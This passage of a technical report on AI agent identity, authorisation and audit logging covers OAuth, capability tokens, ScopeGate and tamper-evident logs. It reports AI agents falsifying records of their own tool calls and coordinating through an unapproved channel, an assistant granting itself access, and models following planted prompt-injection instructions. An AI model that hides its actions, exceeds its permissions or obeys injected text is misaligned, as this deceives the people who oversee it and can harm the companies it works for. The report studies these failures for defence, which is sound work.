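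However, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. Some agents had also communicated through other channels. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified a tool call, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler falsification. When an agent can change the record of its own actions, an investigator needs a second record that the agent can't access.

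There was too much material to read by hand, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and some of the attacking agents had used the same model. The internal research model was no longer available to them or, according to OpenAI, to its own researchers, so they couldn't rerun most of the agents with parts of the context removed, the way the manufacturer's investigator reran hers.

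It is also unclear for whom each agent acted. OpenAI had set the original tasks, and its instructions ruled out the methods the agents used. On the message board, agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. An `act` claim could record each hand-over that went through a login server, but these hand-overs went through a channel nobody had approved. The organisation behind the agents was clear once OpenAI had made the connection, but a complete chain of delegation for all 700 agents may not exist.

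The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover such questions, and that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Tracing a stranger's agent

If the fraudster's email came from an agent, the manufacturer could face the same difficulty as Hugging Face. The manufacturer could see the messages but not who ran the agent. The model's supplier might have a record of the session and the customer's account, but not know that the model's output had been used in a fraud.

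Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. An authorised body, such as the police, puts a marker into something the agent will read and notes the time. It then asks model suppliers to search their logs around that time for the marker and identify the account that received it. The manufacturer's reply to the fraudster, for example, could include an invented case number. If his agent passed the number to its model, the supplier could find it with a simple text search.

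Such a number works only if the operator isn't trying to avoid detection, because other software could remove or rewrite it before the model sees it. For operators who do try to avoid detection, Chocron and colleagues mark the content with several ordinary features, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. They choose *k* features at random from a longer list and don't tell the operator which ones. The supplier reports any session in which its software detects at least *m* of them.

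The table shows how often this found the marked sessions with *k* = 5, and how often it matched an unmarked session. The threshold *m* was 3 for conversations and 4 for the others.

| Setting | No evasion | Operator rephrases everything | Operator rewrites known features | Unmarked sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
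| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In conversations, an operator who knew the list of possible features could usually escape detection. Using more features helps. With nine, the method still found 84.7% of marked conversations after a similar attack, though this result came from a separate test. Rewriting also had a drawback for the operator, since it removed about a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages.

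Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches if 10,000 conversations were in progress during the search period. A stricter setting, with nine features and a threshold of six, would produce about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations even without evasion. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a list of candidates for someone to review.

The method also doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. The authority must get the agent to read its text, which may be impossible if the agent never returns, although a distinctive passage the agent has already read might work instead. The supplier must have kept the session and be willing to search for it. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be under a false name. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and 15 purpose-built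 hacking exercises, so they don't show how well the method would work in a supplier's live service.

### Identification and privacy

Identifying all agents can compromise their users' privacy. South acknowledges that the records auditors need could also let someone track a person's agent across services and build a profile of that person. For example, if an assistant books a clinic appointment, contacts a union and compares loans, and all three services log the same identifier, someone with access to the logs could link these activities to one person.

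One reply is to use pseudonyms. In the OAuth standard, Jones and colleagues say that tokens should contain only the data they need, which may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous. The `sub` claim could contain a random code that only the login server can connect with a name. If the server used a different code for each service, the clinic and the lender couldn't match their records by comparing codes, though they might still match them by comparing times or other details.

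South also describes cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it is authorised, for instance to see medical data, without revealing its identity. These protect privacy better than a fixed code, but South says they remain difficult to fit into existing standards and legal requirements. An investigator would also need a way to find the person behind the agent afterwards, which a fully anonymous proof wouldn't provide.

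Another reply is to reveal an identity only in response to a lawful request. Under Chocron and colleagues' proposed protocol, agents don't have to register or keep disclosing who runs them. The supplier searches sessions within its own systems, and the authority doesn't see unrelated ones. Chocron and colleagues also want suppliers to log requests and review them before acting. But suppliers have to keep their customers' sessions long enough to search them, which reduces privacy for every customer, including those no authority ever asks about. The safeguards also depend on who counts as an authority. A government could put a marker on a banned web page and ask which accounts had been used to read it.

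The objection is strongest for personal assistants that act across many services. It is weak for the manufacturer's agent, because companies already record which employee releases a payment, and an agent's run number contains no information about anyone's private life. The company could keep the full record itself and replace employees' names with codes in any copy it sends to its software supplier.

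## Writing an explicit record of authority

The investigator still can't compare the agent's actions with what the manufacturer wanted, because the manufacturer had no policy on changes to bank details. The manufacturer now gives the agent its own account and wants to write down what the agent may do.

An authority record stores an explicit grant in a form that other people can check. It states who granted what authority to whom, for which task, within which limits, and until when.

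### The fields of a record

The last column shows what the manufacturer might write for its payment agent.

| Field | Question it answers | The manufacturer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Who made the decision? | The finance director |
| Source of the grantor's power | Were they entitled to make it? | Signing rules, version 7, which put payments under the finance director |
| Agent | Who may act? | Invoice-agent, under its own account |
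| Task | What is the authority for? | Paying suppliers' invoices |
| Action | What may the agent do? | Release a payment |
| Resource | What may it act on? | Invoices that match an approved order |
| Value limits | How much may it spend? | 50,000 euros a day in total |
| Conditions | What must be true first? | An employee has checked the bank account with the supplier |
| Expiry | When does the grant end? | 31 December |
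| Passing it on | May the agent give it to others? | No |
| Policy version | Which company rules applied? | Payment policy 3.2 |
| What the approver saw | What did the grantor agree to? | A stored copy of the approval screen |

The record doesn't need to list prohibitions, because the agent may do only what the record grants. The record doesn't mention editing supplier records, so the agent may not edit them. The daily total also stops the agent from getting round the limit on single payments by splitting a payment.

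The record states the source of the grantor's power because nobody can grant authority they don't have. If the technician who set up the agent had signed the record, the agent would have gained no authority, however careful the wording. The record also states the policy version so that a reviewer can later find the exact rules behind a decision. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) numbers each version of the rules for this purpose.

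The copy of the approval screen protects the grantor by showing what they agreed to. If the screen had offered to "let the agent handle invoices" and the system had also stored a right to edit supplier records, the copy would show that the finance director agreed to less than the agent received. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published by Biometric Update, the product manager Vivek Vuppala argues that an approval should cover only what the person saw. Vuppala also wants risky approvals to require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint, because an agent that can click the approve button can grant itself authority.

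### Scopes and detailed requests

A company can store such a record in a document, but the accounting system also needs a machine-readable version it can check. The OAuth token shown earlier contained the scope `release-payments`. A scope is a short label for a kind of access, and this one doesn't specify an amount, supplier or invoice.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured description. A request to pay one invoice could look like this:

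```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier-payment",
  "actions": ["release"],
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "amount": "48200.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee_account": "NL00BANK0123456789"
}]
```

The login server decides whether to issue a token with these details, and the accounting system compares them with the payment it receives. Only `type` is required. The other fields depend on the type, so both systems have to interpret them the same way. If the accounting system ignored `payee_account`, it would accept a payment to any account.

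Vuppala points out that the format doesn't determine what a person may delegate. The company has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed. A separate token for each payment largely avoids this problem for the manufacturer.

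### Tokens that carry their own limits

A capability token gives its holder a specific right and lists the limits on it. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add more limits without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

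The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *n*. Each new limit *c* changes the code *s*:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the list of limits and the latest code. An agent with a macaroon for paying invoices can add "only until 17:00" by using the latest code as the next key. It can't remove an earlier limit, because it would need an earlier code that it doesn't have. The issuer knows *K*, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check that the payment meets every limit.

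Anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it, and only a system that knows *K* can check it. *AgentCap* uses public-key signatures instead, so other systems can verify a token without knowing the secret. It also ties each token to one agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to read the balance.

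The paper tests this with 949 attempted attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some attacks still succeeded because the policy hadn't protected the value that the attacker changed.

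Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also read the descriptions of the users' tasks before writing the policies. A company can do this for accounts payable but not for a general assistant.

### Delegation tokens and payment mandates

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The proposal extends OpenID Connect, the widely used login standard built on OAuth. The user logs in, registers the agent with the login provider and signs a delegation token.

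The delegation token refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. It contains the limits on the agent's authority, and an expiry time or a place to check for cancellation. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal. Any service that trusts the login provider can verify all three tokens.

The token that identifies an agent can also describe what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can read text but not watch video. A patient portal treats the agent as having a doctor's abilities and gives it the full file, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

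According to Blackburn and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate" linked to the transaction by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the transaction's contents change. A program therefore can't use a mandate for one payment to make a different one. Blackburn and colleagues also cite later work that adds checks to stop the same mandate from being used twice when requests arrive together.

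A delegation token or mandate does not show whether the person who signed it may commit the company's money. A warehouse manager's signature, for example, could be genuine even if the manager has no authority to approve a payment.

### A register of who may bind the company

*Provable Authority* describes a design that starts from this problem. An organisation using it keeps a register of who may do what, in which role, up to what limit and with whose additional approval. Each agent's record refers to a numbered version of that register. The paper reports no tests of the system, which its authors' employer, ChainIT, is developing commercially.

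When someone changes a grant, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one. An auditor can then look up what authority the agent had on any past date, instead of piecing it together from helpdesk tickets and backups as the manufacturer's investigator did. An old entry proves only that someone made the grant, so before each payment the system must also check that the grant and the grantor's own power are still in force.

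Blackburn and colleagues then link every approval to one exact payment by means of a hash:

digest = Hash(payer, payee, destination, amount, currency, …, expiry)

After the required approvals, the system issues a credential that works once and only for that digest. The program that submits the payment to the bank recalculates the digest from the actual instruction. If someone had changed the account number after approval, the two digests would differ and the payment would stop.

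The fraudster in the manufacturer's case changed the account before the payment existed, so the digests would have matched. The limit on what the agent may do alone might have stopped him, because in this design a new or changed destination requires approval from a person with their own authority for that payment.

Such an approval doesn't change the agent's general limits. In the paper's example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, the director and a second approver can authorise that payment, but the agent's limit for the next payment is still $5,000.

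| Form | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | The login server | The system that receives the token | Usually, amounts and payees |
| Rich Authorization Request | The login server, in a token | The system that receives the token | How much other tokens have already spent |
| Macaroon | The system that owns the resource; holders can add limits | A system with the secret key | A total shared by several copies |
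| AgentCap token | A policy engine | A gateway in front of the tools | A limit in euros, since it counts calls |
| Delegation token | The person delegating | Any service that trusts the login provider | Whether that person may bind the company |
| AP2 mandate | The user | The parties handling the payment | Whether the user may bind the company |
| ChainIT record | Someone with power under the register | ChainIT's software and the link to the bank | Whether a fraudster has deceived the approver |

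### Passing authority to other agents

If a record lets an agent delegate, the delegated authority may be narrower than the agent's own but never wider. This rule is called attenuation. *AgentCap* states it as five conditions on the new token, marked here with a prime:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

At each hand-over, the action *a* and the resource *r* must stay the same, and the number of calls *b* and the expiry time *e* may not increase. The number of further hand-overs *d* must fall, so the chain eventually ends. Before a call goes through, the gateway checks every link back to the original token.

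Keeping the action and resource the same means the software doesn't have to compare them. It can easily check that 20,000 euros is less than 50,000, but not whether correcting a supplier's address is a narrower right than paying the supplier. Ibrahim and Li observe that such comparisons need an ordering and that the correct ordering depends on the field. AgentCap avoids these comparisons, but as a result an agent that may pay any supplier can't pass on the right to pay just one.

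Ibrahim and Li base their limits on existing structures, such as nested folders. In their model, an agent may open a document only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of delegations leads back to a person who may open the document. For example, if Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, the agent loses access to his design documents when the hour ends, while Bob keeps his access.

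Different organisations may also interpret the same limit differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own structured version of the limit, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent can then correct it before work begins. A reply like this might have prevented the error in the earlier example, where the traveller's budget never reached the booking service.

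### How 50,000 euros becomes 150,000

Suppose the manufacturer changes the record to let its agent delegate, and the agent passes its limit of 50,000 euros a day to three others. Each new limit is no higher than the original, so every delegation satisfies the rule of attenuation. But together the three agents can send 150,000 euros a day, and the first agent can send another 50,000 if it keeps its own limit.

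The rule compares each new limit with its parent's, but the company cares about the total. AgentCap's condition on the number of calls works the same way, and none of its five conditions adds up what several agents have received.

One solution is to split the limit, for instance into 20,000, 15,000 and 15,000 euros. The agents then don't need to coordinate, but an invoice for 18,000 euros will get stuck if it reaches an agent with a limit of 15,000, even if the others have spent nothing.

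The alternative is to count centrally. It isn't enough to look up the day's spending before each payment, because two agents might look at the same moment, both find 50,000 euros available and pay 30,000 each. Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving the money first. A central ledger checks the balance and sets the amount aside in one indivisible step, so no other request can come in between. The amount available is

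available = limit − spent − reserved

The table follows three agents, A, B and C, that share the limit of 50,000 euros.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| A asks for 30,000 and gets it | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| B asks for 25,000 and the ledger refuses | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| C asks for 15,000 and gets it | 0 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| A's payment goes out | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
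| The bank rejects C's payment | 30,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

If the bank doesn't answer, the ledger has to keep the reservation until someone finds out what happened. Releasing it too early could let another agent spend money that has already gone. Blackburn and colleagues also forbid the program to simply try again, because that could pay the supplier twice.

Every agent has to go through the ledger, so payments stop if it fails. That is probably acceptable for supplier invoices, which can usually wait an hour. However, the ledger limits only the total, so the fraudulent payment of 48,200 euros would have fitted within the limit on any quiet day.

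### What people can do with the record

If the record had existed before the fraud, the investigator could have seen at once that both actions broke its terms. The record doesn't cover changes to bank details, and it allows payments of that size only after an employee has checked the account.

The record also helps the finance director find other affected payments. Suppose she learns in November that the condition was badly worded and let some unchecked accounts through. If every payment carries the number of the record it relied on, she can find all the payments made under that record with one search. Ibrahim and Li's model also supports searches in the opposite direction, such as finding which agents can currently open a particular patient's file.

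The finance director can then narrow the grant by issuing a new version, perhaps with a limit of 20,000 euros. The company can still judge earlier payments by the version that applied when the agent made them.

An explicit record also makes an action easier to contest. The finance director could show that the approval screen never mentioned bank details, and the supplier could ask which record allowed its money to go elsewhere. The company couldn't easily claim that the agent had exceeded its authority if the record covered the action. Blackburn and colleagues caution that a court may not accept such records as evidence, and that the records may not settle who bears the loss.

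### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Whoever grants an agent authority has to state what the grant covers. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how a company can limit an agent to the rights it needs when the company can't fully predict what the agent will have to do.

South and colleagues reply that a company should mainly limit resources, meaning the data and tools an agent may use. The company can list folders and databases, but a task such as "draft a financial report" could involve almost anything. It can then send rare or risky requests to a person.

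This works because a limit on resources applies whatever route the agent invents. Vuppala describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. If the application refuses all access changes from the assistant, it blocks that step even if nobody foresaw it.

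The reply is less convincing when the resource the agent needs is dangerous. A coding assistant needs write access to the code it is repairing, and a list of resources doesn't distinguish a good repair from a harmful one. The objection is weak for the payment agent, whose work is predictable.

### From plain language to rules

Most managers can't write rules in a formal policy language. South and colleagues propose that managers describe an agent's limits in ordinary words and let a language model translate them into formal rules. In their example, a user lets an agent read and change the folders for "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model lists the project's folders, blocks one called "financials2023", and shows the result to the user for correction.

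The user may not notice what is missing. If the project also has a folder called "forecasts", the policy will look right even though it leaves financial data open. A folder added later can make a correct policy wrong. An attacker who can influence the translation may obtain extra rights before the agent starts work. South and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave testing the translation to future work.

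*AgentCap* compares its handwritten policies with those of Progent, a system in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed about 81% of ordinary tasks without protection, 78% under AgentCap's policies and 68% under Progent's. Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Translation errors may not account for the whole gap, because AgentCap's developers ran the comparison and the two systems differ in other ways.

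People make mistakes in formal rules as well. One of AgentCap's handwritten policies included a right to delete customers, but no agent could use it because it required a second permission that the policy didn't allow an agent to combine with it. Software found the contradiction before anyone deployed the policy. Such checks can find rules that conflict with each other, but they can't find rules that allow the wrong thing without conflicting.

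### Valid approvals of bad decisions

A record is worth less if the grantor approved it without reading it. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, lists "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among the poor practices that agents are reviving. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on the same post, says NIST describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops an agent that leaves it.

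An authority record is a plan of this kind. The finance director reads twelve lines once a quarter, and the clerk no longer has to click through every payment. The Claude Code users described earlier rejected far more plans than single requests, which is some reason to expect that the director will read the record more carefully than the clerk read each payment. But carelessly approving a record can do more harm than carelessly approving one payment, because the record covers months of payments.

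Even a careful grantor can be wrong. Blackburn and colleagues list risks that remain in their design, including approvers who conspire and an authorised person whom a fraudster has deceived about the beneficiary. If the fraudster had also telephoned the manufacturer, and an employee had checked the new account with him, the finance director might have approved the change with every signature and limit in order. The record wouldn't have stopped the payment, though it would still have shown who checked the account and who approved it.

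### Standards and drafts

The manufacturer can already use some of these forms, while others are proposals.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 scopes, Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standards |
| OpenID Connect | Published standard, in wide use |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft, although the Model Context Protocol relies on it |
| Macaroons | A published design, not a formal standard |
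| AP2 | An industry protocol from Google |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | A research proposal |
| ChainIT's register and records | A company's own design |

The IETF has also been drafting Transaction Tokens, which carry details of an authorisation along a chain of calls. @IT reports that NIST lists them as relevant to agents, together with Rich Authorization Requests and AuthZEN, a shared way for applications to check with a separate policy service whether an action is allowed. Support for standards varies, so a company's login server may be able to issue detailed tokens that its accounting software can't read.

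NIST has mostly contributed guidance so far. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. The principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten.

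The principles are part of the project that Booth and colleagues proposed in February, which now calls AI "super intelligence" because of a federal order on terminology. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes a September plan to demonstrate agent authorisation in software development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk, mentions more than 600 formal responses to the proposal and still describes the demonstration as planned.

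The project is due to end with a practical guide that includes worked examples built from commercial products. Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside an organisation, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. This stage covers the manufacturer's payment agent, but not an unknown agent that emails the company with new bank details.

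## Checking each action and keeping evidence of it

Even if the finance director signs a careful record, the agent can still pay the wrong bank account if nothing compares its payments with that record. The agent's new account has permission to release payments, and that permission isn't limited to invoices with a matching order and a bank account that an employee has checked. Software has to compare each payment with the record before the payment goes out, and the company has to keep enough evidence for an auditor to repeat the comparison later.

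### Offering a tool and authorising a call

A company can restrict an agent by choosing which tools its model may call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls this capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorisation, in which a check outside the model examines each call and its values before the call takes effect. The manufacturer's agent needs the payment tool for its ordinary work, so capability gating can't block fraudulent payments without also blocking legitimate ones. Checking the format of a call doesn't help much either. It would catch a non-numeric amount, but a fraudster's account number has the same format as a supplier's.

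Complete mediation is a long-standing principle in computer security that a system should check every access when it happens instead of trusting a broad credential issued earlier. Surapani and colleagues apply it to tool calls. They argue that each decision must consider both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the proposed action came from, including whether that content was allowed to prompt the action.

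*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, by the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic, examines the public source code of three toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let a company choose which tools are available to an agent, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised.

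LangChain, for instance, looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks the form of the values, and runs the tool. Stripe's toolkit lets a company restrict the kinds of action and the rights of its access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks, such as human approval, so the finding concerns defaults. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report it as a vulnerability in any of the products, and he didn't examine what Stripe's own servers check.

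### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

Missing checks matter more because models often attempted unauthorised calls in tests. Mellafe Zuvic summarises his own tests of 27 models, in which a planted instruction presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. The mean rate of attempts was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The higher rate matters for a job like accounts payable, where the volume of routine work makes a low price attractive.

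In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 and Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised action far more often when the instruction appeared to serve the task than when it was crude. Their rates rose from 28% to 100% and from 3% to 46%, respectively.

These are attempts in a closed test environment, not successful attacks on companies. One person wrote all the attack texts, and the comparison between the two groups has no confidence intervals, so the gap is only a rough estimate. Buying a better model may reduce the number of attempts, but some flagship models also had high rates, so it doesn't remove the need for a check.

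### Five stages

The check that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, ScopeGate, involves no language model. It puts each call through five stages:

1. Scope: the company's policy must cover the tool.
2. Authorisation: each restricted value must be on a list of allowed values.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: a call that changes something must come with a trusted key, a unique reference that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request.
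5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed every stage, and also refuses if the check itself produces an error.

The wording of the third stage comes from a mistake in a prototype, which refused any amount greater than the limit. Computers have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater than another value always returns false, so the prototype accepted a payment of NaN euros. The current version requires proof that the amount is in range, so it rejects NaN.

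Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 attempts to bypass ScopeGate, including altered spellings and missing keys, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. He then gave an attacking model 40 attempts and told it why ScopeGate had refused each call. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Ten harmless calls went through.

The payments were simulated, and the same person built the gate and designed the tests. Ten harmless calls are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one harmless call in five, a test of ten harmless calls would still produce no false alarms about one time in nine.

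### The fraudulent payment at the gate

Suppose the manufacturer turns its authority record into rules for ScopeGate. The table shows how ScopeGate would handle the change of bank details and two versions of the payment.

| Stage | Change of bank details | Payment with supplier number and amount | Payment that also includes the account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover the tool? | No: refused | Yes | Yes |
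| Are the values allowed? | Not reached | Yes, the supplier is on the list | No, nobody has checked the account: refused |
| Is the amount in range? | Not reached | Yes, 48,200 is under 50,000 | Not reached |
| Is there a trusted key? | Not reached | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

ScopeGate would have prevented the original fraud by refusing the change. But if the fraudster instead persuaded an employee to change the details by hand, the agent's payment call would pass, because the call leaves the accounting system to look up the account number. A check on values protects only the values in the call, so the manufacturer should redesign the tool so that the call includes the destination account.

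It also has to keep the list of checked accounts separate from the supplier records. If software copied every new account number into that list, one bad edit would change both the payment and the rule that should stop it. Mellafe Zuvic goes further, insisting that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or before the agent starts work. This would rule out the earlier proposal to have a model translate a manager's words into rules. Writing every rule by hand takes little work for the manufacturer's twelve-line record, but it may be impractical for a general assistant.

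ScopeGate checks each call separately, so the manufacturer would still need the central ledger described earlier to catch split payments. Other combined effects are harder to add up than money, and Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit them as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

A check on single calls can also fail when an approval is reused. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one approval led to several executions after an agent retried or restarted, because the software issued a new single-use token each time. The remedy was for the issuer to store how often each approval had been used.

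The company can run the check inside the agent's application, in a separate program beside it, or at a gateway for all agents. Wherever it runs, the check works only if the agent cannot act without going through it. If the agent can still read a file containing the password to the old shared account, it could use that account to bypass the check.

### What the log has to contain

A log is still necessary when a gate refuses bad calls, because the finance director may discover that a condition was badly worded, or someone may have overridden a refusal. The log should include refused calls too, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

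Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for auditability, each corresponding to a question an auditor has to answer. If an administrator at the manufacturer can edit the accounting log, the log falls short on all five conditions.

| Condition | Question | The manufacturer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment entry gives an amount but no supplier or destination |
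| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It doesn't mention the email or any approval |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor tell whether it complied? | No entry refers to a grant or a rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Three programs share one name |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can change it without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition by the share of actions logged and the share of necessary details recorded for each, because a log can include every action but few details about each. The agent read an email, changed the bank details and released a payment. The accounting log includes two of those three actions, or 67%. To reconstruct the payment, an investigator needs the time, type of action, amount, supplier and destination account. The payment's log entry contains three of those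 five, or 60%.

Context matters because the same action can have different histories. Nian and colleagues describe a policy check that blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. A log containing only the sent email wouldn't show whether the agent had corrected an error or got around a rule.

Gaps in the log are also hard to interpret. If it contains no approval for a payment, perhaps nobody approved the payment, or perhaps the software doesn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase but leave the problem unsolved. The manufacturer could at least make its software write "no approval requested" instead of leaving the field out.

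### Rules that nobody can decide

An auditor who compares a rule with a log can reach three results. The agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field is enough for the third result. Let *F*(*π*) be the set of fields that rule *π* requires and *F*(*L*) the set of fields that the log *L* preserves about the relevant steps. Then

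*π* is decidable only if *F*(*π*) ⊆ *F*(*L*)

The condition fails if a required field is missing from every relevant entry, however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result, but it has a large practical effect.

Suppose the manufacturer has ten rules for payments, and four of them depend on who approved the payment. If the log omits the approver's identity, an auditor can decide at most six:

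decidable share ≤ (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60%

The share of rules that can be checked may be lower, because the other six may need fields that are also missing. Logging ten times as many payments wouldn't raise it. Adding the approver's identity to the log could make it possible to check all ten rules, but only for payments made after the change.

The calculation is slightly too strict because it assumes that checking a rule always requires the same fields. If the finance director must approve payments over 50,000 euros and the agent made none that large, an auditor doesn't need an approver's name to see that the agent complied. The four rules are undecidable only if the agent made payments they apply to.

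In the study of replayed agent logs mentioned earlier, the monitor had to give a verdict even when evidence was missing. Shah and Kathrotia report that it caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. Treating missing evidence as compliance would have avoided those false alarms but risked missing real violations.

The manufacturer should therefore write down its rules first and work out which fields they require. The method covers only rules that a program can check. A program can check "An employee must confirm a new account" if the software records confirmations, but it can't check "The agent must not reveal anything that could identify a customer", because that requires judging the content.

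### Recording more than tool calls

The investigator found that an old migration note had made the agent more likely to obey the fraudster. A log of tool calls wouldn't have shown this, because the software had loaded the note into the agent's context without a tool call.

Shah and Kathrotia therefore place "audit points" wherever the software moves information. They identify eight such transfers:

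- reading something from outside
- assembling the context
- shortening a long history
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- acting
- restoring an earlier state
- delegating to another agent

At each step, the software records its inputs and outputs, the source of each part, the responsible principal and any approval in force. The manufacturer's record would have linked the note to the technician's instruction in month 4.

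They tested this with 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a false claim about a text's source or a reused approval.

| What the log covered | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
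| All transfers, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records that would expose them, so the scores don't predict performance in a company. They do show that some faults don't appear in a log of tool calls. When the researchers removed the information linking each text to its sources, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

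Keeping these records takes little time or storage. A typical transfer took less than a tenth of a millisecond to record and check, not counting checks by a model, and a record averaged 524 bytes. A thousand transfers produce about half a megabyte, plus the stored text that the records point to. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space because the images must be saved, since an investigator can't recover an image of a screen that has since changed.

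### Making changes visible

The auditor also needs to know whether someone altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they protect against this.

| Type of log | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Anyone with access can edit it | Changes leave no trace |
| Append-only | The system accepts new entries but doesn't delete or reorder old ones | Nothing in the entries themselves proves that they are unchanged |
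| Hash-chained | Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| Signed | The system signs entries with a secret key | Someone with the key can sign a false entry |

In a hash-chained log, each new fingerprint *h* depends on the previous fingerprint and the new entry *e*:

*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

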